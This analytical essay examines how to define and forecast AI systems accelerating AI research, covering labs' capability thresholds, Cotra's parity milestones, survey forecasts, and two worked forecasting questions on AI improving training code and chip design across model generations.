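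Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was still below the company's indicative threshold for High. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41, on a test of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. The report is compatible with the announcement, because a system may count as an intern without being as useful as a mid-career engineer. But the threshold concerns the effect on every researcher in the company, and a debugging score is indirect evidence of that.

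FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as "not reached".

Anthropic's case is closer. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In April it said its gains from AI were "well short of" the current threshold, a lasting doubling of progress.

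Under METR's October estimate, the answer now depends so much on wording that two careful judges could reach opposite verdicts. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's baseline is 2018–2024, when progress was probably slower than in mid-2025. Compared with those years, the pace of progress may well have doubled already, though AI did not cause all of the increase.

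OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is even less well defined. Altman called it "a legitimate AI researcher". OpenAI's September post describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, talks of "a whole research lab in a data center". One competent agent would satisfy Altman's description but fall far short of Pachocki's.

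### The parity milestone

Cotra's milestones define AI's share of the credit more clearly. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares what would happen to a field if all the people left with what would happen if it lost all its AI systems. AI reaches adequacy when it can make progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when progress would speed up if the people left.

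Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year. Without AI it would make 40, and without people 10, so it has not reached parity. A few years later it would make 30 without AI and 45 without people, so it has reached parity, even though losing its researchers would still cut its progress by more than half. Cotra's earlier, stricter definition of full automation required that loss to be less than 25%, so AI alone would have to make more than 75 units.

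Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. This makes six milestones and separates the software loop from the hardware loops. She thinks AI will reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

Adequacy is hard to check because no company will send all its researchers home to test for it, and Cotra herself expects that people won't easily be able to tell when AI first reaches it.

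A company could try a smaller version by giving one of two similar projects to people without AI and the other to agents without people. METR's trials suggest that few people would agree to work without AI. People may also still matter most for long-term choices, and a short trial would miss the damage from making those choices badly.

### Why the published forecasts cannot be compared

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about faster AI progress. The main question in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* was whether, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the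 experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

This threshold is very demanding because growth compounds. If, from 2018 to 2024, training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, then effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year. To grow three times as fast, it would have to rise by a factor of 13.5³, or about 2,500, every year. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 550-fold a year, while the highest recent estimate is tenfold.

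METR carefully defined effective compute as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. But the question relies on a theoretical panel of experts to judge the two models' relative economic value, and nobody has appointed this panel. The question also doesn't require AI to cause the acceleration, so an enormous increase in spending on chips would count.

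The conditional forecasts are more informative because they show where the two groups disagreed. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their median probabilities of acceleration were 20.5% and 18%. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about how likely acceleration would be if it did. METR treats all the results as only suggestive because the groups were small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

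Jack Clark's forecast of May 2026 concerns a different event. He put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with "no-human-involved" at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same forecast as a 60%-plus chance of a model "fully training its successor". Being able to do this is different from having done it, because a company might have a capable system for years without letting it train a successor. Clark's forecast also sets no limit on cost or time.

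*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises another set of forecasts from 2026. It puts the median date for parity in AI research at early 2031, compared with early 2030 for Cotra.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | End of 2028 | 20% |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR, 2025 | The same | End of 2028 | 8% |
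| Clark, May 2026 | AI can train a more powerful successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% |
| *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE*, 2026 | AI reaches parity in AI research | End of 2028 | 30% |
| The same | AI automates coding | End of 2028 | 39% |
| The same | AI outperforms top experts | End of 2028 | 19% |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports that a model crossed its AI research threshold | End of 2027 | About 31% |

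One person could consistently believe both Clark's 60% and the experts' 20%, because the two forecasts are about different events. An AI system might train its successor alone but take as long as people do, or effective compute might grow three times as fast with people still in charge. The three forecasts from *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE* have the same source and deadline but range from 19% to 39%, so the definition alone can double a probability.

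The dates of the forecasts also matter, because METR's participants answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. Following one forecaster on one question is a better way to see how opinion has changed. For example, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE* raises one forecaster's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%.

FutureSearch's 31% is the chance that Google DeepMind both crosses the threshold and reports it. That could mean a 62% chance of crossing and a 50% chance of reporting it if it does, or 39% and 80%. Google DeepMind's framework commits it only to aim to inform government authorities, and only if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with, so the public might never hear of a crossing.

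### A worked question about code

In the example below, one developer releases three models, A, B and C, in that order. Another forecaster could reasonably choose higher or lower numbers.

*Before 1 January 2030, will an AI developer complete two successive cycles in which AI improves the training of the next model, and that model is better at making such improvements?*

The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

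1. Agents running on A change the code or methods that train B, and agents running on B do the same for C. The releases are at least three months apart, and C follows A within two years.
2. Agents propose, write and test the changes. People may set the goal and the budget and approve the result. Methods that people had already published or recorded inside the company do not count.
3. In each cycle, training without these changes would take at least 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same score on a fixed set of tests. The changes also account for at least a third of the rise in effective compute from one model to the next, on a logarithmic scale. The developer checks this at three model sizes, the largest using at least 1% of the released model's training compute.
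4. Each model receives the same unfamiliar training program and the same budget, and works on it without human help. B's improvement is at least 20% larger than A's, and C's at least 20% larger than B's, again on a logarithmic scale.
5. Two of three evaluators, named in advance and independent of the developer, confirm all this from the code history, the training logs and the tests. If no developer gives them the necessary records by 1 July 2030, the question is void.

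If effective compute rises sixfold between A and B, AI's changes must contribute a factor of at least 1.8, the cube root of six. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, that corresponds to about four ECI points. In the fourth condition, if A makes the unfamiliar program twice as efficient, B must make it about 2.3 times as efficient and C about 2.7 times.

The second condition rules out a false positive in which agents simply applied known techniques that the company's engineers had never had time to try. It is harder to rule out that B is a better researcher than A mainly because the company gave it more training compute. The third condition ensures that AI contributed substantially, but up to two-thirds of the rise could still come from elsewhere. To settle this, the company would have to train B again without AI's changes and compare the two versions as researchers, which would roughly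 double the cost.

A false negative is likely if people and agents work closely together. Suppose people propose every idea, and agents make research three times as fast by running and debugging the experiments. The feedback might be strong, but the answer would be no because the agents didn't propose the changes. Forecasters who care about the pace of progress should therefore ask about it separately. A false negative could also occur if AI's improvements worked only at full scale, since the tests may use as little as 1% of the compute.

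The question would be void if the company data were missing. If missing data counted as a no, forecasters would partly be predicting how secretive companies are. But voiding the question could bias results toward yes, because a company might invite the evaluators only after it had succeeded. The evaluators should therefore arrange access before A's agents start work.

Public data would not replace the company's records. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders estimate the number of researchers and compute use from public sources, but these figures can't show who devised a change to private code. A developer could make the question much easier to resolve by publishing its code history and training logs.

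### A worked question about chips

The hardware question involves a longer chain, in which model A improves chip 1, which is used to train model B. Model B then improves chip 2, which is used to train model C.

*Before 1 January 2036, will AI-made improvements to chips carry over through two successive generations of chips and models?*

The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

1. Agents running on A improve the design of chip 1, and agents running on B improve the design of chip 2. As in the code question, agents propose, write and test the changes.
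2. Developers use chip 1 for more than half of the computation that trains B, and chip 2 for more than half of the computation that trains C. This includes the computation with which a model produces practice attempts during reinforcement learning.
3. Each chip does at least 20% more training work per dollar than it would without AI's changes. Engineers compare two finished layouts, with the same manufacturing process and memory and the best commercial tools applied to both. They then check their predictions for the AI-improved layout on the manufactured chip.
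4. Each model receives the same unfinished chip design, tools and budget. B's finished design does at least 5% more work per dollar than A's, and C's at least 5% more than B's.
5. Independent evaluators decide as in the code question, and the question is void if they don't receive the necessary records by 1 July 2036.

The deadline is late because factories take a long time to produce chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months to reach tape-out, and most of its production comes about two years after that. With three more months to train a model, one cycle takes about three and a half years and two cycles take about seven. A 2030 deadline would mostly test how quickly factories can make chips.

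The 20% threshold is well above the published record. AI's changes to Jalapeño probably saved at most about 5% of the main die. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 20% more training compute adds a little over one ECI point. That gain is too small to isolate by comparing B with A, so the question tests the chip and the models' design ability separately.

Two known cases show how a false positive could arise. AlphaEvolve's edit to a TPU circuit would fail the third condition, which compares finished layouts, because ordinary design software found the same saving. Architect Labs' Redwood would fail the second condition, because it ran the model that helped design Redwood's successor but didn't train that model.

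The same conditions could cause a false negative. They would exclude a chip that only runs finished models, even if it made design agents much cheaper, and a faster architecture that engineers chose only because AI could write the kernels for it. They also exclude improvements to the manufacturing process, because the comparison holds the process fixed. Forecasting those routes would require separate questions.

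Missing data are a bigger problem for chips than for code, because the developer, the factory and the suppliers of design software all have secrets to protect. The developer's engineers could compare the layouts while the evaluators watch, and publish only the percentages. If the companies refused, outsiders could still rent both chips and time the same training program on each. That would show how much faster chip 2 was than chip 1, but not how much of the improvement came from AI.

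Forecasters could also ask whether chip 1 and model B will meet their parts of the conditions by the end of 2030. The answer would let them revise their forecast for the whole chain before 2036.
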